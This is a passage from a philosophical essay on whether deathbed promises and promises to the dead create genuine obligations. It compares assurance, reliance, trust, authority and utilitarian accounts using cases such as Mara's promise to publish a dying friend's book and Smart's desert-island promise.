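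A defender of Scanlon can point out that assurance is sometimes valuable to people who can do nothing with it. Someone may want to know that a dreadful event won't happen even though they could neither prevent it nor prepare for it, and a dying author is in much the same position. But if Tom wanted only peace of mind, Mara gave it to him in full, and she can't take it back by burning the manuscript. The defender needs to say that Tom wanted a true assurance and that the burning means he never had one. Friedrich and Southwood (2011) notice in *Promises and Trust* that Scanlon comes close to saying this in places, but they set the idea aside because nobody could ever break a promise if promises always gave a true assurance. Scanlon's defender could say instead that a promise aims at a true assurance and may fail to give it. Tom would then have died with a mistaken belief about his book, which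 brings back the dispute over whether a false belief is bad for a person who never discovers the mistake.

Assurance may not be what creates the duty even between living people. Friedrich and Southwood describe Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta and promises not to do it again. Berta says she isn't convinced but will give him one last chance. Albert has a duty to be faithful even though he hasn't assured her of anything, and that lack of assurance would hardly excuse another affair. Similarly, Tom might have told Mara that she would never get round to doing what she promised, but thanked her anyway.

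Owens also argues that assurance can exist without a duty to perform. Suppose someone wants to know that you will stay away from a party, and you reply that you would love to go but your doctor expects a vaccine to keep you in bed. This may be more reassuring than a promise, since medical facts are less likely to change than intentions. But if the doctor turns out to be wrong, you are free to go, perhaps after giving a warning. If a need for information produced promissory duties, it is hard to see why a prediction wouldn't produce them too.

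Judith Jarvis Thomson bases the duty to keep a promise on reliance. In her view, a promisor invites the promisee to plan on the assumption that she will do what she promised. The duty arises when the promisee accepts, and a promisor who breaks the promise fails someone she invited to rely on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter condition, which requires that the promisee actually suffer some loss.

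Friedrich and Southwood test Thomson's account with a deathbed case. Emily has refused for forty years to make peace with her estranged daughter, Gabriela. Her husband Frank, who has always wanted them to reconcile, is dying. Emily takes his hand, tells him that she is going to sort things out with Gabriela and asks him to trust her. He thanks her and dies. Both knew that Frank could no longer make plans, so Emily can't have been inviting him to rely on her. Friedrich and Southwood think that she would still wrong him if she didn't try to reconcile with Gabriela.

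This counts against Thomson's account when the promise comes in the last minutes of a life. But suppose Tom lived for another six weeks, in which he could have asked his sister to publish the book or left money for a printer in his will, and did neither because Mara had given her word. He would then have relied on her completely while he was alive.

Tom's reliance may even make Mara's duty stricter than it would have been had he lived. People who merely raise expectations can often meet their obligations by giving a warning. In another of Owens's examples, a man predicts that he will join a demonstration, and the organizer saves him a seat on the coach. If he changes his mind, he need only say so in time for someone else to take the seat. But Owens adds that a person who made a prediction on weak evidence may have to make it come true if others would otherwise suffer a significant loss and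 neither warning nor compensation is practicable. Owens is not discussing the dead, but his reasoning seems to apply to a promisor who has let a dying man plan around her. Mara can no longer tell Tom to ask his sister, and she can't compensate him, so publishing the book is the only way left to make sure that he was not wrong to rely on her.

However, this argument works only if Tom lost something. He gave up other ways of getting the book published, but whether he lost anything by doing so depends on whether a book's fate can affect the well-being of a dead author. If Thomson's account requires a loss, it can be no stronger here than the case for posthumous harm. If it requires only that Tom accepted Mara's invitation to rely on her, then she has failed him, but we still need an explanation of why this wrongs a man who no longer has plans she could upset.

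### Trust

Friedrich and Southwood think that someone who makes a promise invites trust, which involves more than reliance. For Tom to trust Mara to publish the book, he must have a certain faith in her character where the book is concerned, and the book must matter to him. If he expected her to publish it only because she was afraid of his family, he would be relying on her without trusting her. When Mara promises, she shows that she recognizes what the book means to him and invites him to have that faith in her. Once he accepts, or perhaps so long as he doesn't refuse, she has a duty not to betray the trust she invited, which she would do by breaking the promise.

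They also offer a case of reliance without trust. Two prisoners on death row need each other's help to escape, and each invites the other to count on him only because their interests coincide. If one tells the other that he is backing out before the other has done anything in reliance, his obligation ends. A promisee doesn't have to accept such notice, so Albert can't free himself from his promise by telling Berta in good time that he has decided to have another affair.

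Friedrich and Southwood present deathbed promises as a strength of their account. Emily asked for Frank's trust and got it just before he died, and they think this explains how she would wrong him by doing nothing. But Gabriela is alive and might want her mother back, so our sense that Emily must act could come partly from what she owes her daughter, much as Susie's duty to Jane's children could come from the children. Friedrich and Southwood also never explain how anyone can betray a man whose trust ended when he died. They expect readers to agree that Emily would wrong Frank.

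A defence of their view might start from the fact that people can betray a friend who is asleep and never finds out. This is a betrayal because the betrayer asked for the friend's trust and the friend gave it. Tom and Mara both knew he was dying, and he trusted her specifically about what she would do after his death. If his death ended her duty, she had invited him to trust her about a period in which she would owe him nothing. The critic will answer that a sleeping friend still exists and, in the ordinary sense, still trusts. That is true, but his continuing trust may not be what makes the act wrong. If a husband stops trusting his wife because of a false rumour, it is still wrong for her to be unfaithful.

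### Authority

Owens argues that people often want the right to decide what others will do, not just information about it, and that promises exist because they can grant this right. A driver who promises a friend a lift gives up some authority over his own evening, and the friend takes on that authority by accepting. Owens borrows Kant's description of the promisee as taking possession of the promisor's choice. The promisor breaks the promise by acting as if the decision were still his. On this view, a warning isn't enough because a driver who kept the right to change his mind would have given the friend no authority.

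Tom's death seems most damaging to this account, because he can't decide anything. Friedrich and Southwood make the objection about Frank, arguing that Emily would have had no reason to give him authority over whether she made peace with Gabriela when both knew he would not be there to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Taylor argues that theories which appeal to a promisee's possible exercise of power over the promisor cannot accommodate promisees who are dead or absent.

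How serious this is depends on whether promisors must perform if the promisee requires it or unless the promisee releases them. Owens sometimes writes the first and sometimes the second. The difference doesn't matter among the living, because a friend waiting by the car will either ask for the lift or decline it, but it does matter for Tom. If Mara must publish only when he requires it, her duty lapses because he can no longer require anything, although one might treat what he said in hospital as a standing demand. If she must publish unless he releases her, her duty remains because he never released her.

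Owens does not choose between these when the promisee is dead, but some of what he says favours the view that the duty remains. He distinguishes having authority from controlling what happens. A smoker may insist that whether he smokes is his decision, while doubting that his decision will make any difference. Owens also thinks that promisees often welcome a promise as a sign of respect for their capacity to decide something important to them. Tom could have valued that respect in the hospital without expecting to give Mara any further instructions.

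Friedrich and Southwood doubt that authority explains promising at all. Their example is Henry, who can't find a wife and gives a matchmaker, Indira, absolute authority to choose one for him. If he then refuses to marry the woman she picks, Indira may think him foolish, but he hasn't wronged her. Owens could reply that Henry granted the authority to serve his own interests, not Indira's. Tom's case is different in that respect, because he wanted the book published and Mara knew it.

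### The case against all four accounts

Taylor considers the assurance, reliance, trust and authority accounts and concludes that none of them supports a duty to keep promises to people who are now dead. On Taylor's view, a son whose mother made him promise never to sell the family farm does not wrong her if he sells it after her death, although he might wrong someone living. Likewise, trustees do not wrong a dead philanthropist if they abandon the terms they promised to keep.

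Ashley Dressel reaches a similar conclusion in *Directed Obligations and the Trouble with Deathbed Promises* (2015) by dividing the theories differently. Some theorists hold that promisors owe performance to promisees because a promise gives the promisee rights, others because it puts the promisee in a special position to suffer harm. Dressel concedes that both kinds of theory make good sense of many promises, but argues that neither kind, in its current form, can accommodate a duty to keep a promise that falls due after the promisee's death.

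Given these conclusions, either Mara owes Tom nothing or the theories are incomplete. Liberman (2020) points out that most theories of promising cannot explain some apparently genuine obligations, so one more case would not be surprising. Philosophers build these theories partly to account for convictions about particular promises, and the conviction that Mara should not burn the manuscript is at least as firm as any theory of where the duty comes from. But that conviction could be correct even if she owes the duty to somebody other than Tom, or to nobody. Only the more specific conviction that she would wrong Tom by burning it counts against Dressel and Taylor.

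### A claim acquired in life

The most direct answer to Ott is that Mara gave her word to a living man. When Tom accepted her promise, he acquired a claim that she act after his death. If she burns the manuscript, she violates the claim held by the antemortem Tom, the man he was before he died, so the argument doesn't require a corpse or a ghost to hold a claim now. George Pitcher, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, argued that we can wrong the dead, and he defended this thesis separately from the thesis that we can harm them.

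This answer also avoids an objection that Ott raises against duties based on the interests of the dead. So many people have died, wanting so many things, that these duties would multiply. Wisnewski concedes that they could stretch back over centuries, from a grandmother's wish that her family remember her birthday to an ancient Greek's hope of finding readers throughout history. Ott complains that he couldn't choose where to do his laundry without harming some former laundromat owner. Promises don't multiply duties in this way, because Mara's special duty to Tom comes from a promise she never made to the ancient Greek.

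The timing problem still arises for wrongs. Heathwood warns that anyone who thinks a person must exist at a time to be harmed then may think the same about being wronged. Defenders of posthumous harm usually date the harm to the victim's lifetime, but dating wrongs this way is unattractive because it would mean that Mara was already wronging Tom in the hospital, while she held the manuscript and sincerely intended to publish it. It is more natural to date the wrong to the day she burns it, but Tom no longer exists then.

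Lukas Meyer's work suggests how this could be possible. In *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, which discusses what the living owe to the victims of past injustice, Meyer argues that an act can change the relation between a living person and a dead one by really changing only the living person. When Mara burns the manuscript, she becomes someone who broke her word to Tom, even if nothing happens to him. Living promisees can be wronged in the same way. If you break a promise to a friend who is travelling abroad, you wrong him at once, even if no effect reaches him. Taylor's causal objection, that a later event can't make someone worse off in the past, therefore has much less force against posthumous wrongs than against posthumous harms.

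Meyer defends the surviving duties position, on which a duty can outlast the right that gave rise to it, and does not say that Tom's claim continues. His example is a fictional Alfred Nobel, who has the money for a science prize but has neglected to mention the prize in his will. He has an accident while hiking with his friend Barbara, and both realize he will die before help can come. He asks her to promise that his fortune will go to the prize, as if he had written it in his will, and Meyer asks why she should keep the promise.

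Nobel's death ended his right but not the reasons for it, and Barbara is alive to act on them. Some of those reasons are general. People care about what happens after they die, and they can rest easier if others can bind themselves to act then. Such promises depend heavily on trust, because the promisee can never check whether they are kept. Meyer infers that other people have reason to impose sanctions on Barbara if she breaks her word. But he insists that there is also a reason particular to Nobel, namely that Barbara gave the promise to him and he had a right to its performance. Without this reason, he argues, we could not distinguish her duty from one owed only to her contemporaries and perhaps to future people.

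This account shows well how Tom can help to explain Mara's duty although he no longer exists, but it may not show that she owes the duty to him. One of Mara's reasons for repaying a bank loan might be that a clerk, now dead, approved it, but she doesn't owe the clerk the money. Meyer can answer that the clerk never had a right to repayment, whereas Tom had a right to see the promise kept, and that Mara still owes the duty to him, as she did when it began. Ott would have to say that a duty is no longer owed to anyone once the matching right ends. Neither has an argument that the other must accept. Still, Meyer's position gives Ott's question a possible answer that involves no surviving person and no posthumous harm.

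### Wrong without harm

Ott's argument also assumes that people have duties only to those they can harm or benefit. The driver who refuses his friend the promised lift is a counterexample, or close to one, because the friend has a legitimate complaint even though the walk home does him good. Heathwood notes that Ernest Partridge accepted posthumous wrongs but rejected posthumous harm. Levenbook has remarked that people generally resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than that of posthumous harms.

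Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that breaking a promise cannot be a "bare wronging", a wrong that sets back none of the promisee's interests. On their account, a promise has a point, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake. That reason exists even without the promise, and promising turns it into a duty. They could say that the driver's friend still had some interest in being driven, such as comfort, even if the walk would have been better for him overall.

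On such an account, Mara has a duty to Tom only if she would have had some reason to publish the book for his sake even without the promise. If nothing done after a man's death can be for his sake, she had no such reason, and the promise created no duty to him. But doing something for a person's sake may not require making the person better off. People who finish a dead friend's work commonly say they are doing it for the friend, and many of them would deny that the friend gains anything. If what they say makes sense, Tom's hope for his book gives Mara a reason to publish it for his sake, and her promise turned that reason into a duty.

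### Promises to someone already dead

A graveside promise has much less to support it. If Mara had spoken only at the headstone, she would have assured Tom of nothing, and he could not have relied on her. He would have acquired no claim while alive, so there would be no earlier right for Meyer's reasons to explain.

Friedrich and Southwood hold that a genuine invitation needs some chance of acceptance, so the trust account has trouble with promises to the dead. If you send a wedding invitation to a great-great-grandmother who can't leave her hospital bed, you are trying to make her feel part of the occasion and are not really inviting her to come. Mara's words at the headstone would be even further from an invitation. Friedrich and Southwood leave open whether a promisee must accept an invitation or merely not reject it, and the dead never reject anything, but a genuine invitation would still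 need a chance of acceptance. The authority account has a similar problem. Owens says that we usually take a promisee's silence as consent because most promises are welcome, but that makes sense only for a promisee who could have spoken.

Albrecht's account avoids this difficulty because the dead don't have to accept the promise themselves. A promisor who is already responsible for the promisee can accept it on the promisee's behalf, as a parent does for a young child.

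Philosophers disagree even about the parental case. Friedrich and Southwood hold that nobody can make a promise to an infant, because an infant can't understand an invitation to trust. Nick Leonard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, thinks that we plainly owe it to small children and people with severe cognitive limitations to keep our promises to them, and that theories requiring sophisticated attitudes from promisees are therefore wrong. If Leonard is right, not every promise requires the promisee's own acceptance.

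The argument is harder to extend from children to the dead. A child who can't accept the promise of an education today can benefit from it later, or complain if it never comes. Albrecht requires the promisor to be responsible for the promisee's moral and personal development, and a dead child has stopped developing. A father may feel as responsible as ever, but he would have to explain what he is now responsible for. Also, if he both makes the promise and accepts it for the child, he may seem to be bound only to himself, and Hobbes dismissed that kind of bond. Albrecht could reply that a proxy has to act in the promisee's interest, just as a parent who accepts money for a child isn't free to spend it on himself.

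Mara was Tom's friend, not his guardian, so Albrecht's argument probably doesn't apply to her. The case for an obligation would be stronger if Tom had asked her to publish the book before he died and she had put off answering until the funeral. Hallie Liberto, also discussed in the Encyclopedia, argues that a promisee's acceptance can sometimes come after the obligation begins. If acceptance can come late, perhaps it can also come early, as a request made before the promise. Without a request, the vow at the headstone adds very little to whatever reason Mara already had to respect Tom's wishes. She might be ashamed to break it, but doing so would not betray any trust Tom placed in her, and he gave up no other plan because of it.

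### The accounts compared

The verdicts below cover Mara's promise in the hospital and the same words spoken at the headstone, assuming in the second case that Tom had never asked her to publish the book.

| Account | What creates the duty | What the breach consists in | Promise in the hospital | Promise at the headstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Mara intentionally gives Tom an assurance he wants | Making the assurance false | Binding on the wording of Principle F, doubtful on its rationale | Not binding |
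| Reliance | Tom accepts an invitation to plan around her | Failing someone who relied on her | Plausible if he had time to make other plans, weak if he was minutes from death | Not binding |
| Trust | Tom accepts an invitation to have faith in her character | Betraying that trust | Binding, if one can betray trust after the truster's death | Not binding |
| Authority | Tom accepts the right to decide whether she must publish | Acting as if the decision were hers | Binding if the duty holds until he releases her, not if it needs his demand | Not binding |
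| Surviving duty | The reasons behind the right Tom had in life | Ignoring reasons that outlast the right | Binding, though perhaps not owed to Tom in the full sense | Not binding, since he never had the right |
| Acceptance by proxy | Someone responsible for Tom accepts for him | Failing to perform what the proxy accepted | Not needed, since Tom accepted | Probably not binding on a friend, arguable for a parent |

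## If the dead cannot be wronged, is there still reason to keep the promise?

A man dying on a desert island asks his friend, who controls his fortune, to give it to a jockey club, and the friend promises to do so. After being rescued, the friend decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart (1956) argues in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* that he ought to give it to the hospital.

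Smart was defending act utilitarianism, which he called extreme utilitarianism. On this view, an action is right if no alternative would have better consequences, and a promise matters only because of the effects of keeping or breaking it. Smart therefore never asks whether the dead man still has a claim. His case is useful to anyone who agrees with Ott and Taylor that Mara can't wrong Tom, because it shows which reasons for keeping a promise remain when the promisee has no claim.

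Smart argues that the hospital would do more good than the jockey club, and that breaking the promise won't weaken anyone else's faith in promises because nobody else knows of it. Breaking it would slightly weaken the survivor's own habit of keeping his word, and he would have to lie and say "the hospital" whenever someone asked what his friend wanted. Smart accepts that these harms are real but doesn't think they outweigh the good the hospital would do.

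Smart also admits he is "pretty sure" that he would keep the promise in practice, though he attributes this to his moral habits, which don't settle what he ought to do. He admits too that if he broke the promise and the truth came out, perhaps through a note in a bottle, other people could rationally condemn or punish him even though he had done the right thing. Here he draws on Henry Sidgwick, who distinguished the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising it. Suppose a man pulls a stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and the stranger is Hitler. The rescue was a disaster, but we should still praise the rescuer because we want people to go on saving strangers from drowning. For the same reason, we should go on blaming people who break promises to the dead.

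The admissions are consistent with Smart's theory. But a critic may suspect that Smart would keep the promise because he has a reason that his theory leaves out.

### Why the promise has to be secret

The utilitarian W. A. Pickard-Cambridge listed the evils that a broken promise usually causes, and his opponent repeats the list in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* (Ross, 1939). The promisee loses a benefit and is disappointed. The promisor loses some of his reputation, and with it some of his power to do good. Society loses some of its general confidence in promises. On the island, death rules out the disappointment, and also the lost benefit if nothing that happens after death can be good or bad for a person. Secrecy rules out the damage to the promisor's reputation and to society's confidence. If the man had made his promise within earshot of other patients in a hospital ward, he would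 have had the usual strong utilitarian reason to keep it.

Ross had already described a similar case. A dying man hands his property to B, who promises to pass it on to C. C knows nothing about the promise, and B believes that the dead know nothing either. On utilitarian principles, B should give the property to whoever would make the best use of it, and Ross points out that this might be B himself. Breaking the promise looks generous in Smart's hospital case, but the same reasoning would allow B to keep the property, which Ross calls an outrageous breach of trust. Smart could answer that people exaggerate their own needs, so B should distrust any calculation that comes out in his favour. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the case where B has calculated correctly.

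Ross's alternative is that a promise creates a duty of its own, which other duties can outweigh. He suggests thinking of a promised benefit as *n* times as binding as the same benefit unpromised, where *n* is always more than 1 and is much more when the promise was very explicit. The promisor should keep the promise unless

good done by breaking it > *n* × good done by keeping it.

Ross gives no values for *n*. If *n* were 3 and the jockey club would do ten units of good with the money, the hospital would have to do more than thirty to justify breaking the promise. For Smart, *n* is 1, so anything more than ten would be enough.

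The formula gives less support for keeping the promise to Tom. If nobody would read his book and nothing can benefit him now, keeping the promise does no good, and any multiple of zero is zero. Ross does say a promise binds more strongly the more the promisee values the service, and Tom valued this one highly. But someone who thinks Tom's wishes stopped mattering when he died would need a reason to count how strong they had been.

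### Utilitarian replies

Narveson (1971), in *Promising, Expecting, and Utility*, tried to revive the utilitarian account of promising, which many philosophers had given up on. He had already discussed a desert-island promise in 1963, and Edward's *Little-known objections to utilitarianism* summarizes his version, which is adapted from Roderick Firth. You and Jones are marooned together, and Jones grows flowers. He falls ill and asks you to look after them when he is dead. You promise, although you have no interest in flowers and tending them will make nobody happier. A utilitarian has to say that there is no moral value in tending them, whereas most people feel that there is some. This case is harder for utilitarians than Smart's, because breaking your word would only gain you some free time and would not benefit a hospital.

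Narveson's later position accepts a good deal of this. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) reports his claim that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise once the promisee clearly no longer cared about it. In Narveson's view, people don't think of the obligation as independent of the good they do the promisee by keeping the promise or the disappointment they would cause by breaking it. That is plausible when the promisee is alive. If Jones had recovered and lost interest in gardening, he would have released you by telling you not to bother. But Jones died wanting you to tend his flowers. People's readiness to drop a promise when the promisee has lost interest is poor evidence of what they think when the promisee died still wanting it kept.

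Páll Árdal, whom Liberman also discusses, thought deathbed promises were too unusual for us to learn much about promising from them. He added a utilitarian reason to keep them, which is that people die happier if they know that survivors generally keep such promises. But Jones has already had this comfort by the time you decide whether to water the flowers, and if you secretly break your promise, no one else will lose it.

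Liberman's own example suggests that the problem doesn't depend on death. Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has sat on the tarmac for hours. He asks her to promise to write a one-star review of the airline, and she does. He will never find out whether she wrote it, and one more bad review will make no difference to anyone. Liberman thinks that Alyssa still has at least a weak obligation to write it. If so, a promise can bind even when keeping it does no good. The island cases would then be hard for utilitarians because they too remove the good effects of keeping a promise. But Liberman grants that intuitions about such small matters are unclear and that a committed utilitarian probably won't share this one.

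### Following a rule when nobody is looking

Other utilitarians judge rules by their consequences, then judge actions by those rules. John Rawls argued in 1955 that the practice of promising is justified by its usefulness, but that the practice doesn't let someone defend breaking a promise by recalculating the consequences, much as the rules of baseball don't let a batter claim a fourth strike on the ground that it would make for a better game.

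In Brad Hooker's version, which Liberman examines in detail, the right code of rules is the one that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. Hooker argues that this code would not let people break a promise whenever keeping it seemed to do no good. Keeping promises is often a nuisance, so people would talk themselves into using that excuse too often, and those who had been promised something would never feel secure.

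This reply handles secrecy much better than an appeal to public trust does. The survivor can hide what he does with the money, but people would know about a rule that nearly everyone has absorbed. If the rule allowed people to redirect a dead friend's fortune whenever nobody would find out, the dying man would have known that, and he could have taken his friend's promise to mean only that the money would go wherever his friend later thought best.

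Suppose that following a rule gives the best results 99 times in 100, and you know that this case is the exception. Smart calls obeying the rule anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compares someone who does this to a sailor whose almanac is right 99 per cent of the time. The sailor learns, by a method that never fails, that the almanac is wrong about his position, but still steers by it.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ship's position doesn't depend on whether sailors trust the almanac, while the security that promises provide does depend on people's unwillingness to recalculate. Smart can answer that the dying man has already had his security by the time the survivor decides. We may therefore have good reason to raise people who wouldn't think of breaking such a promise, but that doesn't give the survivor a reason to keep it once he has thought of breaking it.

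Liberman has a different worry, that Hooker's argument may rule out excuses we want to keep. People who are eager to escape their promises will also be too quick to decide that someone deceived them into promising, or that a more important duty has come up. If the need for security rules out one excuse, it may rule out these as well. Liberman suggests that Hooker could let third parties judge the excuses and punish people for bad ones. That might work for most promises, but there are no third parties on the island.

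### What the living have at stake

Ernest Partridge, who denied that the dead have interests, based the reason for keeping the promise on the interests of the living. People can imagine the world after their deaths and care about some of what will be in it. They want to provide for it now, but they can do so only if they expect others to carry out their wishes. So they have an interest in maintaining the customs and laws that protect the wishes of those who died before them.

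Partridge imagines that Alfred Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. This would not have changed Nobel's life, which was already over. But if people commonly treated wills this way, nobody could count on their own will being followed, and Nobel might never have endowed the prizes. Partridge therefore regards the prizes as a benefit of society's willingness to respect the wishes of the dead.

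The argument works well for Nobel's will, which was public. It is weaker for the man on the island, since a breach that nobody discovers doesn't reduce anyone's confidence. Ross had made this point against Pickard-Cambridge, who asked what would happen if society stopped condemning broken promises. That is a different question from what will happen if I break a particular promise. Ross doubted that even a public breach usually does much damage. He thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 left impartial observers more convinced that states should observe treaties.

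Partridge has an answer, because he addresses his argument to people choosing rules for a society, not to someone deciding whether to keep a particular promise. People choosing rules would want them to cover secret promises, since some of their own may be secret. He doubts that someone who kept faith with the dead purely to protect his own plans should be called conscientious. On his account, a good person keeps the promise out of loyalty to the dead friend, and the social argument explains why we should want people to have that loyalty. But Partridge, much like Hooker, gives a good reason for having the rule, and Smart's survivor can still ask why he should follow it this time.

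Taylor allows that breaking a promise to a dead person could wrong someone living, and that this might give us reason to keep the promise. If Susie neglected Jane's children, the children would be the ones wronged. In the island case, the jockey club loses a large gift, but it never knew about the gift and nobody had promised it anything. The club could be wronged only if a promise made to one person can give rights to another.

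The people the survivor lies to have a clearer complaint. If the dead man's brother asks about his last wishes and the survivor says he chose the hospital, the survivor deceives the brother about something that matters to him. Secrecy protects public trust only because the survivor is willing to lie in this way. But this reason not to lie gives the survivor no reason to pay the jockey club if nobody ever asks, or if he refuses to answer.

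A later promisee might also have a complaint. Suppose another dying friend asks the survivor to look after her affairs because she believes he has always kept his word. If he says nothing about the jockey club, he lets her rely on a record he knows is false. The more often people rely on him this way, the less plausible it is that his secret affects nobody.

### The friendship and the survivor's integrity

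Mara might find all this beside the point, since she would probably say she is publishing the book because Tom was her friend. Franchitti bases an account on this kind of reason. Close friends commit themselves to each other's interests, and both understand that some of those interests extend beyond their deaths. When one friend dies, the other's commitment continues unless something cancels it. Franchitti concedes that this may not be an obligation in the traditional sense, because the person it would be owed to no longer exists. But the commitment is still directed at the dead friend, since the survivor cares about the interests because they were that friend's.

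Franchitti connects this with grief. A bereaved person knows a great deal about someone, such as their favourite song or what they found funny, and suddenly has no use for the knowledge. Part of grieving is finding new ways to use it, such as bringing purple flowers to the grave of someone who loved purple. Overseeing the publication of Tom's book would draw on almost everything Mara knew about him. Franchitti also thinks that a relationship can go better or worse after one person dies, and that neglected commitments may show it was weaker than it seemed.

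This reason holds even if the promise was secret, because Mara still knows what Tom meant to her and what she said to him. But the account offers little support for promises between strangers, so it would not help if the two men on the island had met only in the lifeboat. It also gives Mara a reason to look after Tom's book even if she had never promised to, so it doesn't explain what her promise added, except perhaps by making a vague commitment definite. And Franchitti holds that the commitment binds because Tom's interests continue to exist, which Partridge denied. A more cautious version would be that the friendship gives Mara a reason to act on the interests Tom had, whether or not they are still anybody's interests.

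Mara might also keep the promise for the sake of her own integrity. That reason, too, holds even if no one else would find out, because she would know she had broken her word. This reason is hard to state without circularity, though. Smart counts damage to the survivor's character among the harms of breaking the promise, but Ross argues that if we fear for our characters, it is because we already think the act detestable. If breaking the promise were right, it ought to improve a person's character.

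Alastair Norcross, whose case Liberman describes, offers utilitarians a way to respect integrity without accepting the duty. John promises his dying grandfather to return a statue to the long-abandoned temple from which the old man stole it. On the way, a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it, and selling would do more good. Norcross thinks John ought to sell. But someone with a proper commitment to promises would find that hard, and if John could do it easily, he might do less good over his life. Liberman doubts that this is always true. Where it is true, it explains why we admire John for going on to the temple, but Norcross still has to say that John chose wrongly.

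Philip Pettit has suggested that keeping promises might be good in itself, so that a consequentialist could count it among the good results of John's journey. Peter Railton replied that keeping promises is good only because it shows qualities such as integrity, loyalty or gratitude, which are already moral goods. Consequentialists usually want to explain moral goods by other kinds of good, such as pleasure or friendship, so Pettit's proposal would change the structure of their theory.

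One way out of the circle is to ask whether the promisor would do the same thing openly. A survivor who told everyone he was supporting the hospital instead might be mistaken, but he would not be a hypocrite. Smart's survivor can't be open, because his case for the hospital depends on nobody knowing that he broke his word. He wants other people to keep trusting promises while he privately treats them as optional. That looks like a failure of integrity even if he owes his dead friend nothing, though a utilitarian could defend his secrecy as tactful.

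### Honouring the dead so that others will honour us

People sometimes defend respect for the dead as a kind of exchange between generations. We carry out the wishes of people before us, and people after us will carry out ours. This can be a causal claim that if Mara keeps her promise, others will be more likely to keep their promises to her. It can also be a claim about fairness, since Mara benefits from a practice of keeping such promises and so ought to do her share.

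The causal claim is sometimes true. If Mara's daughter watches her mother spend a year correcting a dead friend's proofs, she may take more trouble over her mother's wishes later. But an example influences people only if they see it, so the man on the island gains nothing by setting one. Even in public, one person's example usually has very little effect on a custom that millions of people keep up. If Mara wanted her own book to appear after her death, she would do better to spend the year looking for a publisher than correcting her friend's proofs.

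Smart describes a case in which a man's act would set no example for others. During a drought the authorities forbid people to water their gardens, and the man considers secretly watering some flowers to give anonymously to a home for old ladies. If most of his neighbours obey the rule, Smart sees a case for watering them. But if most people reason as he does, Smart says he clearly should not, because what is rational for him is rational for all of them, and together they would use up the water. Similarly, if everyone reasoned like the man on the island, no dying person could rely on a private promise. D. H. Hodgson argued more generally that promising could never get started in a world of utilitarians, although Liberman thinks replies from Narveson and others have weakened the argument. Smart's survivor lives among people who mostly keep their promises for non-utilitarian reasons, so this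 reasoning doesn't rule out breaking his.

Brecher (2002) argues in *Our Obligation to the Dead* that, promises aside, we have an obligation to the dead because they helped to make us who we are. A debt for something already received doesn't depend on witnesses. But Brecher suggests that we may fulfil this obligation by remembering who the dead were and what they did, which Mara could do while leaving the manuscript in a drawer. Brecher also believes that the dead can have interests, so the argument is less useful to someone who thinks we can't owe the dead anything.

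The fairness claim doesn't depend on anyone seeing the promise broken or on anything being owed to the dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later based the duty to keep promises on the principle of fairness, under which people must do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Someone who makes a promise and then breaks it free-rides on everyone who keeps theirs. The man with the secret flowers likewise free-rides on neighbours whose gardens are turning brown, whether or not they find out.

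The secret promise Ross describes fits this principle better than the one Smart describes. B received the property only because the dying man trusted B's promise, so B has plainly gained from the practice. Smart's survivor already controlled the money, and promising gained him perhaps only the satisfaction of comforting a friend. Mara is somewhere in between. She gained nothing from Tom, but she used the practice to make him believe her, and she may one day want somebody to make her the same kind of promise.

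The argument still has a gap, because a just practice might let promises lapse when the promisee dies. Rawls's rule of promising allows for excusing conditions, and the promisee's death could be one. Partridge's argument helps fill this gap. A practice with that excuse would be worse for nearly everyone, since no one could obtain a binding promise about what happens after their death. People also don't treat death as a general excuse, so Mara would be claiming an exemption that others don't allow themselves.

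T. M. Scanlon objected that accounts like Rawls's identify the wrong victim. If a friend breaks a promise to you, the main complaint should be yours, not that of everyone who takes part in the practice of promising. This is a serious objection between living people, but it has much less force for someone who has concluded that Tom can't be wronged, because then Tom has no complaint for the account to leave out. The people Mara would treat unfairly are those who have kept burdensome promises to their own dead when they could have got away with breaking them, and many of those people are still alive.

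## When may a promise to the dead, or a dead person's wish, be set aside?

Mara may have good reason to keep her word, but Tom can no longer release her if publishing the book becomes too great a burden. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick observed that people ordinarily think we should keep promises to the dead, although nothing can injure them any more. But he also treated it as an exceptional case, with no easy solution, when the promisee has died and so can't annul the promise. One of his conditions for a clearly binding promise is that the promisee could still release the promisor but doesn't want to, and Mara's promise has not met that condition since Tom died.

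National High School Ethics Bowl's *The Wishes of the Dead*, a case written for school debates, describes a dying woman, Yvonne, who asks her partner Zaina for three things. Yvonne has convinced herself, with no real evidence, that caffeine caused her illness, so she wants Zaina never to drink coffee again. She also wants Zaina to use the large sum of money she is leaving to set up a permanent trust that funds only research into caffeine and disease. Finally, she asks Zaina not to remarry. She gives her blessing to other relationships, but wants marriage to remain something Zaina shared only with her.

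Zaina promises all three. Ten years later, she has kept her word but has doubts. She hardly misses coffee, but avoiding it seems silly. There is still no conclusive evidence against caffeine, and the trust's money could do more good elsewhere. Her partner of several years has also proposed.

### Who could release Zaina?

One answer is that nobody needs to, because Zaina's duties lapsed when Yvonne died. But then the promise not to remarry stopped binding her just when it could first make a difference, the same problem that arose with Susie's funeral poem. This answer also treats the three requests alike, although Zaina has different doubts about each.

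Another answer is that nobody can ever lift the duties, since only Yvonne had the power to. A duty that nobody can cancel may still be outweighed by another, so Zaina could take caffeine if a doctor prescribed it. Otherwise, she would have to keep a promise that Yvonne might gladly have dropped. It seems wrong to count Yvonne's silence as a refusal, because unlike a living promisee who refuses a release, she never heard the request.

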